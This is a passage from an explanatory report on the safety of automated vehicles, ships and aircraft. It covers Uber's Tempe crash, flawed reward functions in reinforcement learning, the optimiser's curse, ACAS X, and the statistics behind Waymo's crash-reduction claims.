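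If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the car should brake when the probability of a hazard exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, as in the example of the flooded road. If the designers treat a miss as only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 1/101, or about 1 per cent, and the car ignores hazards with probabilities between 0.1 and 1 per cent. If the true ratio is 1,000 and the probability of a hazard is 0.5 per cent, driving on does as much harm on average as five false alarms, while braking does about as much as one.

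Designers have good reason to worry about false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. If a car meets a real emergency once in 100,000 miles and its software wrongly detects one every 100 miles, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Changing the detection threshold only trades false alarms for missed emergencies, or the reverse, while better sensing can reduce both.

The threshold also depends on whether someone else will prevent the accident. If a human driver fails to step in a fraction h of the time, the average loss from a miss is h × c_m. With a ratio of 1,000 and a driver who fails one time in 100, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A designer who trusts the driver can therefore let the car ignore far more potential hazards.

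### Uber's crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself when it killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), developers of such systems rely on machine learning, but engineers had chosen the braking rules that mattered in this crash.

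The road was dry and had street lights, but there was no crosswalk at that point. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
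| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted that she would cross, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way.

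At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car's software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds the car could no longer do so, and the software recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, but it didn't alert her. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this pause because of false alarms.

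When the second was over, the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

During that second, no degree of certainty would have made the car brake, so the design depended entirely on the operator. This amounts to a threshold of 100 per cent, which makes sense under the threshold rule only if a miss does no harm. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. If an operator fails 34 per cent of the time, a miss that would otherwise be as bad as 1,000 false alarms is on average as bad as 340, and the threshold should be about 0.3 per cent. Uber had cameras that recorded its operators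 but rarely reviewed the video. It had also stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash.

The pause may have mattered less than the braking limits. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted at once. If braking had instead gone straight to Uber's limit of 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Even if it had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at about 35 mph.

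Uber switched off the standard Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, so in this respect the experimental car gave pedestrians less protection than the one Volvo sold. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

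The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly while drugs were impairing her judgement.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s³. The new software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, which gives software much more time to check its detections.

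### Rewards for the wrong thing

The threshold rule assumes that designers know what they want to avoid and only have to weigh it correctly. In reinforcement learning, they have to express everything they want from a trip as a reward, and they often use a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what they want. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and develops simple tests for flaws in reward functions.

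One test compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which researchers could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher.

Suppose a reward function gives a car 1 point per kilometre and deducts C points for a crash. On a 20 km trip, crashing halfway scores 10 − C and staying parked scores 0. If C is 5, crashing scores 5 points more than parking. Raising C to 100 makes this crash score worse than parking, but driving still scores better overall if the car averages more than 100 km between crashes. The break-even distance in kilometres equals C, so the designer needs a penalty of a million points to make parking score better for any car that crashes more than once in a million kilometres.

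Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine published functions. Even under the strictest, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by their rough estimate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they said was not comparable with real roads.

Researchers use small penalties for crashes because the car crashes constantly early in training and can learn never to move if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

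Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 driving papers rewarded the car for a driving habit instead of an outcome. Some rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. All eight research groups that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This probably catches blatant faults, and Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the papers. But a reward that works in the situations where its designers tuned it may fail in others. The findings concern published research and don't show that commercial robotaxis have the same flaws.

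Later researchers have worked on finding and repairing flawed reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, but the measure can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from what they believe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a hand-written reward function. People compare the trained controller's behaviour with that of a reference controller, and the method changes the reward only where it was wrongly high.

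Others object to combining all objectives into one score. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) describes a common reward design that leads to disaster when a single stationary obstacle blocks the way to the goal, and arranges the objectives in a hierarchy instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) also ranks its objectives, and reports that most reward functions in the literature still combine objectives into one number.

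Designers who rank safety above progress still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. All driving carries some risk, so a system that always put safety first would keep the car parked. A usable ranking has to treat risks below a chosen limit as equal. Rewarding safe conduct directly can have a similar problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every moment without a collision among the rewards in use, and a car can collect that bonus by standing still.

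### Learned collision avoidance at sea

Reward functions for ships have similar weaknesses. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) describes a simulated ferry that earned 500 points for reaching its goal and lost 100 for a collision, with smaller rewards for progress and a penalty for taking time. Counting only the points at the end, a ferry that reaches its goal on a fraction q of trips scores an average of

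500q − 100(1 − q)

This is above zero when q is more than 1/6, so a ferry that collided on four trips out of five would still score higher than one that stayed at the quay. In the test, the trained ferry reached its goal on 57.2 per cent of trips and collided on 42.8 per cent.

The reward clearly fails Knox and colleagues' test, but it may not have caused most of the collisions. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to obstacles that the simulator had placed close to the ferry or directly in front of it. If the ferry could not avoid a collision from its starting state, a larger penalty would have made no difference.

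Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026), in *JaxNaviSim*, used more realistic traffic, drawn from the recorded movements of more than 30,000 vessels in and around the Singapore Strait in 2024. They trained controllers on data from January to September and tested them on data from October to December. They rewarded controllers for progress and arrival, and penalised them for passing too close, colliding or leaving the area. They also trained controllers to imitate recorded ships, without using a reward.

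Learned controllers could reach most of their destinations, but they collided in 20 to 45 per cent of test passages. Some of these collisions may be artificial, because the other ships replayed recorded tracks and could not give way. Adding a safety layer that forecast the traffic a short time ahead and adjusted the controller's actions cut the collision rate to between 1 and 3 per cent without changing the reward. Even one collision in every hundred passages is more than any port could accept.

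A safety layer can also act before the controller chooses. In *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer removes any of 18 headings that a geometric calculation shows to be unsafe, and the controller chooses from the rest. Cui, Zeng and colleagues trained the controller entirely in simulation and then used it to steer a 17-ton unmanned vessel through congested waters. The trial succeeded, but a trial with one vessel can't reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand passages.

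By contrast, *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) makes compliance with the international collision regulations one of seven terms added together in the reward. In principle, a ship could then make up for breaking a rule by scoring well enough on the other six. Removing unlawful actions altogether would prevent this, but the ship would still need an option when every action breaks some rule.

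### The optimiser's curse

A controller can have the right objective and still overestimate how well its chosen plan will work. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a decision analysis paper, showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero.

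Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1. The errors are zero on average, but the plan with the highest estimate is likely to have a large positive error. The table shows how much the chosen plan's estimate exceeds its true value.

| Equally good plans | Average overestimate of the chosen one |
|---|---|
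| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose a ship's computer compares 100 tracks, all of which would pass 500 metres from another vessel, and chooses the one with the largest estimated distance. If the errors are independent and each estimate has a standard error of 100 metres, the chosen track will appear to pass at about 750 metres on average. It would appear to satisfy a rule requiring 700 metres, although none of the tracks does. A faster computer that compared more tracks using the same sensors would overestimate the distance by more.

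The curse is weaker when the estimates share their errors. If one radar error shifts all 100 distances by the same amount, it doesn't affect which track is chosen. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the average overestimate would fall by half, from 251 metres to about 125. The curse is also weaker when one plan really is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some simulation results in their original article, but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

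None of this makes it wrong to choose the plan with the highest estimate if all the estimates are equally reliable. The mistake is to believe the number attached to it. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − average)

Here τ is the spread of the true values and σ is the standard error of the estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, points out that Smith and Winkler and a parallel article from the following year used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates such averages and spreads from the data.

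The correction can change which track an optimiser chooses when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose tracks pass at 500 metres on average, with a spread of 100 metres. A familiar track has an estimate of 640 metres and a standard error of 50, so its corrected distance is 612 metres. An unusual track has an estimate of 700 metres and a standard error of 150, so its corrected distance is about 562 metres. Without the correction, the optimiser would choose the unusual track because it would ignore the greater uncertainty in that estimate.

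The curse would be hard to recognise in an accident investigation, since one overestimated distance looks like an ordinary error. An operator could detect it by comparing predicted and actual distances over thousands of manoeuvres. If the chosen tracks regularly pass closer than predicted, while predictions for randomly selected tracks are right on average, the curse is probably the cause.

### Margins used up

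In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described what they called highly optimised tolerance. Their best-known model is a forest where sparks fall more often in some places than in others. A planner who wants as much timber as possible puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common. The forest then loses little to the fires the planner expected, but it can lose a lot if sparks begin to fall elsewhere.

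The same applies whenever protection is limited. Suppose a fleet meets a common hazard 100 times a year and a rare one once a year, and the harm from each event is 1 divided by the number of units of protection against that hazard. If the fleet has 11 units to divide, total harm is lowest with 10 against the common hazard and 1 against the rare one, because the ideal shares are proportional to the square roots of the frequencies.

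| Rare events in a year | Harm with the optimised split | Harm with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as expected | 11 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 110 | 36.4 |

Total harm can change here, unlike the quantity that Bode's integral holds constant. The optimised fleet does better than an unoptimised one until the rare hazard becomes ten times as frequent as expected, and worse beyond that point.

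In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a more gradual loss of margin. People at work try to save money and effort, and each saving moves them a little closer to the boundary of safe operation. They see the saving immediately, but usually can't see how close the boundary is. One of his examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew were under pressure to sail on time, and the bridge had no light to show whether the doors were closed.

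An optimiser can remove a safety margin in a single calculation if its formula doesn't include that margin, whereas the drift that Rasmussen described took many decisions by people who could have noticed that something was wrong.

### Ship speed and routes

In voyage planning, every margin uses extra fuel. Over the normal range of speeds, a ship's fuel use per hour rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so its fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square. Sailing 10 per cent slower saves about 19 per cent of the fuel for the voyage. An optimiser with a fixed arrival time will therefore choose the lowest steady speed that gets the ship there on time.

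A ship with 240 hours to cover 3,600 nautical miles can sail at 15 knots and arrive exactly on time. If a storm then delays it by 12 hours at the halfway point, it must cover the rest at 16.7 knots, which uses about 23 per cent more fuel per mile. If its engine can't manage that in the prevailing seas, the captain must arrive late or take a shorter route through worse weather. Planning for 12 spare hours would mean sailing at 15.8 knots and burning about 11 per cent more fuel on every voyage. The owner pays for that fuel each time, but benefits from the spare hours only when something goes wrong.

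A slower ship gives its crew more time to avoid other vessels, so the highest speed is not necessarily the safest. The danger comes from having no reserve of time or power.

IMO's energy-efficiency limits for new ships, which came into force in 2013, gave builders a reason to fit smaller engines. That year IMO also issued guidelines on the minimum power a ship needs to manoeuvre in bad weather. Later efficiency rules let owners of existing ships limit their engines' power, provided the crew can override the limit in an emergency. In both cases IMO kept the efficiency target and added a separate rule to keep enough power available for safety.

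Route planners also need a margin for forecast error. Suppose a planner forbids waves above 6 metres, and the shortest permitted route runs along the edge of a storm, where the forecast is exactly 6 metres. If the forecast has a standard error of 1 metre, the waves will exceed the limit about half the time. They will exceed it more often if the optimiser selected this route from many because its forecast was unusually low. Lowering the planning limit to about 4.4 metres reduces the chance of waves above 6 metres to 5 per cent, but lengthens the voyage.

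People also use up this margin without an optimiser. In 2015 the American cargo ship *El Faro* sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin, killing all 33 people aboard. The captain had chosen a route close to the storm and relied on weather software with hours-old information, although newer reports were available on the bridge. His officers had suggested changing course. A route optimiser might have kept the ship well away if it had current forecasts and a firm limit on wind and waves, but it might have chosen much the same route if it had the same outdated forecasts and no such limit.

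### ACAS X and its calculated advice

In one aviation example, optimisation improved safety. Since the 1990s, airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), conventional automation that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The FAA commissioned a replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) gives its two main aims as fewer nuisance alerts and a lower risk of near mid-air collisions. ACAS X is an intelligent control system because engineers computed its rules by optimisation, although the version for airliners uses a table of costs rather than a neural network.

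*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains how the table is calculated. The method first describes the encounter as a Markov decision process, a model with a set of possible states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to the next, and a penalty for each outcome. The penalty is very high for a near collision and low for an alert. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. At each earlier step, it gives every action a total penalty equal to its immediate penalty plus the average penalty of what may follow.

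In a much smaller example, two aircraft are 0, 1 or 2 levels apart in height. The penalty is 1,000 if they are at the same level when they meet, and 1 for each step with an alert. Without an alert, the gap stays the same 80 per cent of the time, and one aircraft moves up a level relative to the other 10 per cent of the time and down a level 10 per cent of the time. With an alert, the gap grows by one level 90 per cent of the time and otherwise stays the same.

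| Levels apart | One step before they meet | Two steps before they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alert 101, wait 800 | Alert 12, wait 81 |
| 1 | Alert 1, wait 100 | Alert 1.1, wait 10.9 |
| 2 | Alert 1, wait 0 | Alert 1, wait 0.1 |

The second column of costs is calculated from the first. For aircraft 1 level apart with two steps left, waiting has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a cost of 101 and an 80 per cent chance of leading to a cost of 1, so its expected cost is 10.9. An alert has a much lower cost. When the aircraft are 2 levels apart, waiting is better because there is still time to alert the pilots if the gap closes.

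These probabilities cover uncertainty about what the aircraft will do next. ACAS X accounts for uncertainty about where they are now separately, when it consults the table in flight. Suppose the sensors give a 70 per cent chance that the aircraft are 2 levels apart and a 30 per cent chance that they are 1 level apart, with one step left. The average penalty for waiting is then 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the penalty for an alert is 1, so the system alerts the pilots.

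The real table has many more states. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the system chooses among 16 kinds of advice on climbing or descending, or gives none, and interpolates when an encounter falls between points in the table.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17 to 54 per cent compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. ACAS X also had significantly better alert rates. RTCA, an American standards body, accepted the system as the next standard in September 2018.

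These figures come from large sets of modelled encounters because mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare for accident records to allow a direct comparison. The result is still impressive because ACAS X improved on both kinds of error, whereas changing the alert threshold would have reduced either collision risk or the number of alerts while increasing the other. ACAS X did better because its table accounts for how the encounter may develop and when it is safe to wait.

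The objective was also unusually close to what people wanted, because it penalised near collisions and unnecessary alerts, the two main things a collision-avoidance system should prevent. Engineers could change these penalties, recalculate the table and test the result. Mykel Kochenderfer, an aerospace professor at Stanford who helped develop the method, stresses the need to model the full range of possible outcomes. Stanford HAI reports in its summary of an interview with him that validating such systems often requires billions of simulations. Testing on encounters that engineers did not use to choose the penalties also guards against the optimiser's curse, because a design that did well on the first set only by luck has no advantage on the next.

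ACAS X also adds to existing protections, since air traffic controllers still keep aircraft apart and pilots can still look out of the window for other aircraft. If airlines and regulators used the lower collision risk to justify flying aircraft closer together, they would lose some of the added safety margin.

The method behind the ACAS X table is hard to transfer to a city street. A table with five variables and 30 values for each has about 24 million states, which a computer can work through. A table for a car surrounded by ten other road users needs 40 variables, because each road user has two coordinates, a speed and a direction. Even with ten values for each variable, that makes 10⁴⁰ states, too many to calculate one by one. Designers of automated cars therefore have to search a small selection of plans or train a neural network to estimate the costs. Both approaches reintroduce the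 estimation errors that the ACAS X table largely avoids.

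## How far the safety of such systems can be measured

Engineers judged ACAS X on modelled encounters because airliners almost never collide. Safety is hard to measure in any very safe system, because the fewer accidents it has, the longer it takes to count enough of them for a comparison.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle has accidents independently of one another, at a constant but unknown rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

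P(no accidents in n miles) = e^(−λn)

If it does drive n miles without an accident, testers can reject any rate that would have given such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and

95 per cent upper bound on the rate = 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest likely accident rate when a test has produced no accidents. After 300,000 miles without an accident, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the vehicle has fewer than one accident per 100,000 miles, but not fewer than one per million miles.

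*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

| Rate to match | Distance or time without a failure | How long a test would take |
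|---|---|---|
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 9 weeks with 100 cars |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 1,000 years with 1,000 aircraft |

The cars in the table drive day and night at 25 miles an hour, and the aircraft fly 3,000 hours a year.

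Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that the cars kill nobody. Estimating the fatality rate, rather than an upper limit on it, takes far longer. The relative error of a count of x events is about 1.96/√x, so Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20 per cent would require 96 deaths. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. They concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence that such cars are safe, whether the measure is deaths or injuries. A few million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate only if they injured nobody, and Kalra and Paddock expected real cars to have some injury crashes.

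The aviation figure of one per billion flight hours is the usual limit for each type of failure that would destroy an airliner. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators divided that rate among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures to get the limit for each.

### The limits that researchers described in 1993

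Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked in 1993 whether any shortcut could confirm such a low failure rate for software. The most promising one was to run two separately written programs side by side. If each program fails about once in 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testers could confirm each program's failure rate in about 95,000 hours of testing, which is feasible with many computers.

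But the calculation works only if the failures are independent, and Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on that. To prove independence at this level, testers would have to look for joint failures directly, which would take as long as testing the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a different argument the same year. Suppose an observer has no idea of the failure rate and regards every rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another x hours without one is

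t/(t + x)

A system that has run without failure for 10,000 hours has only an even chance of doing so for the next 10,000. An observer who knows that the designers were careful can reasonably be more optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this, but they doubted that good design methods or past experience could justify extrapolating the rest of the way, from thousands of hours of testing to a billion hours.

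Both papers are about what testers can show before a system enters service. A system may be safer than anyone can yet prove, so the extremely low accident rates of airliners do not refute either paper. Both arguments also hold only if the test hours resemble later hours in service. For a learned component, distribution shift can break that condition even if nobody changes the software.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

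When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the 55 cars in Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. No other operator has published a comparable record. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it drove most of its miles as a commercial service, not in a test before release.

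| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The figures include every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was to blame. Working back from the percentages gives about 3 serious crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 injury crashes, where they would have had about 1,024. Because chance has a large effect on a count as small as 3, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. For injury crashes the range is narrower, from about 79 to 85 per cent.

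The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is slightly lower in San Francisco, at 0.67 against 0.86 in Los Angeles, but most of the difference comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The estimated reduction therefore depends heavily on how Waymo's researchers calculate the human rate.

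### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The researchers start with police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. They count only crashes involving passenger vehicles on the types of road being compared, which exclude freeways, and divide that count by the miles people drive there. They then make three choices that affect the result.

The human crash rates used to judge Waymo count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. Waymo's record counts crashes per mile driven by its own cars, like each driver's record in this example. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, which comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo with the lower rate would make it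 look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

The researchers also raise the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The true proportion of unreported crashes may differ between cities. The researchers don't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, although people probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

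Finally, they give more weight to the streets where Waymo drives most. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo employees, explains why this matters in San Francisco. The first test area was quieter than the county average, but after the commercial launch the cars spent more time in dense districts where the expected human crash rate was over 30 per cent above the average. If this weighting had raised the human crash rate used for comparison by 30 per cent in every city, removing both it and the correction for unreported crashes would still leave Waymo with about 66 per cent fewer injury crashes, so the adjustments would account for only part of its advantage.

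The benchmark doesn't yet account for time of day. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that, according to Waymo, its fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average human driver. Driving at night is more dangerous, so the current benchmark is probably too low and unfair to Waymo. *Do time of day and day of week matter* describes work on a benchmark that uses hourly traffic volumes. But Waymo parks its cars before some storms, which biases the comparison in its favour.

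The average human driver is also a low benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. It is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know what would happen if Waymo replaced some of its traffic. A sober, careful driver who wonders whether a robotaxi would be safer than driving home needs the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers. Nobody can currently calculate that rate, because no one records how many miles such people drive in that state.

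### A different mix of crashes

Waymo also breaks down its injury crashes by type. The table compares its cars with the human benchmark over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Benchmark | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
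| Other listed types | 196 | 32 | −84% |
| All listed types | 989 | 167 | −83% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17 per cent of the benchmark but 53 per cent of Waymo's total. Waymo has roughly half as many of them as the benchmark, but they make up a larger share of its total because it has far fewer crashes of other types. Someone who looked only at a list of Waymo's crashes might conclude that the cars had a special problem with rear-end collisions.

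In most of these collisions, the other driver ran into the robotaxi. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. A robotaxi has little control over whether the driver behind hits it.

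The 40 per cent drop suggests that abrupt braking by the robotaxis does not have a large overall effect on such crashes, though a smoother driver might be hit even less. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crashes for all American operators with a national sample of police reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Driverless vehicles were stationary at impact in 52 per cent of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven vehicles, so there was no sign that they were hit because they stood still unusually often.

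Jang also found that the shares of crashes involving a single vehicle or a turn across another vehicle's path were less than 60 per cent of those for human drivers. This fits Waymo's own breakdown, although Waymo accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless crashes in the sample. An earlier study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding found that accidents were nearly twice as likely as for human drivers when turning and about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. Their data included cars with partial automation and a human driver, so the result may have little bearing on robotaxis.

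No listed type of injury crash became more common. But Waymo's categories group crashes by how the vehicles collided, not by what caused them. If a car braked for a figure painted on a van, as in the invented example at the beginning, and someone hit it from behind, the crash would count as front-to-rear. Crashes with new causes can therefore be counted under existing categories. Crash counts also leave out the school-bus violations that injured nobody and most of the harm from fleet-wide stoppages.

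### Independent studies and insurance claims

Waymo employees wrote most of the company's safety studies, and the company has an interest in the results. Waymo responds that the crash data come from federally required reports, that several of the studies have passed peer review, and that anyone can download the files and repeat the calculation.

IIHS did its own calculation for 2021 to 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contacts, so Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read each description and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police in 22 per cent of the crashes.

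According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. That is 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, or roughly 59 to 75 per cent fewer once chance is allowed for. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent, almost exactly Waymo's own figure, although the methods differed.

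The results vary by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. The reduction in San Francisco may be smaller because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the busy districts where Waymo's cars mostly drive.

These measurements still rely on Waymo to report its own mileage and on operators to describe their own crashes. Jang found evidence that the wording of these descriptions matters. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but a language model that read the operators' descriptions identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end results.

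Insurance claims provide another measure of safety. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, 88 and 92 per cent fewer than for human drivers. The figures were 86 and 90 per cent fewer when compared with drivers of recent cars that have modern safety equipment. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as an unpaid partnership and says that the human baseline came from over 500,000 claims.

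These are liability claims, so they reflect who was responsible, whereas Waymo deliberately counts crashes regardless of responsibility. There were only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected for human drivers, and with so few claims the true reduction could be as low as 71 per cent.

An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, which somewhat inflates Waymo's advantage. Jang found that 28 per cent of the driverless vehicles' crashes in one comparison injured someone, against 66 per cent for human drivers. When the driverless vehicle had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty vehicles explained about 42 per cent of the gap. If the same ratio held for Waymo's whole record, having passengers in every car would raise its injury crashes from 183 to about 285 and lower the reduction from 82 per cent to 72. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard,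 and that crashes in which they deploy have also fallen by 82 per cent, which is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain the whole result.

The evidence hardly extends beyond Waymo. IIHS counted 50 crashes for Cruise and 10 for Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, that a human driver would probably have reported, but neither company published its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Zoox's 10 crashes would be about two and a half times the human rate if it had driven one million miles, and a quarter of the human rate if it had driven ten million. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous analysis.

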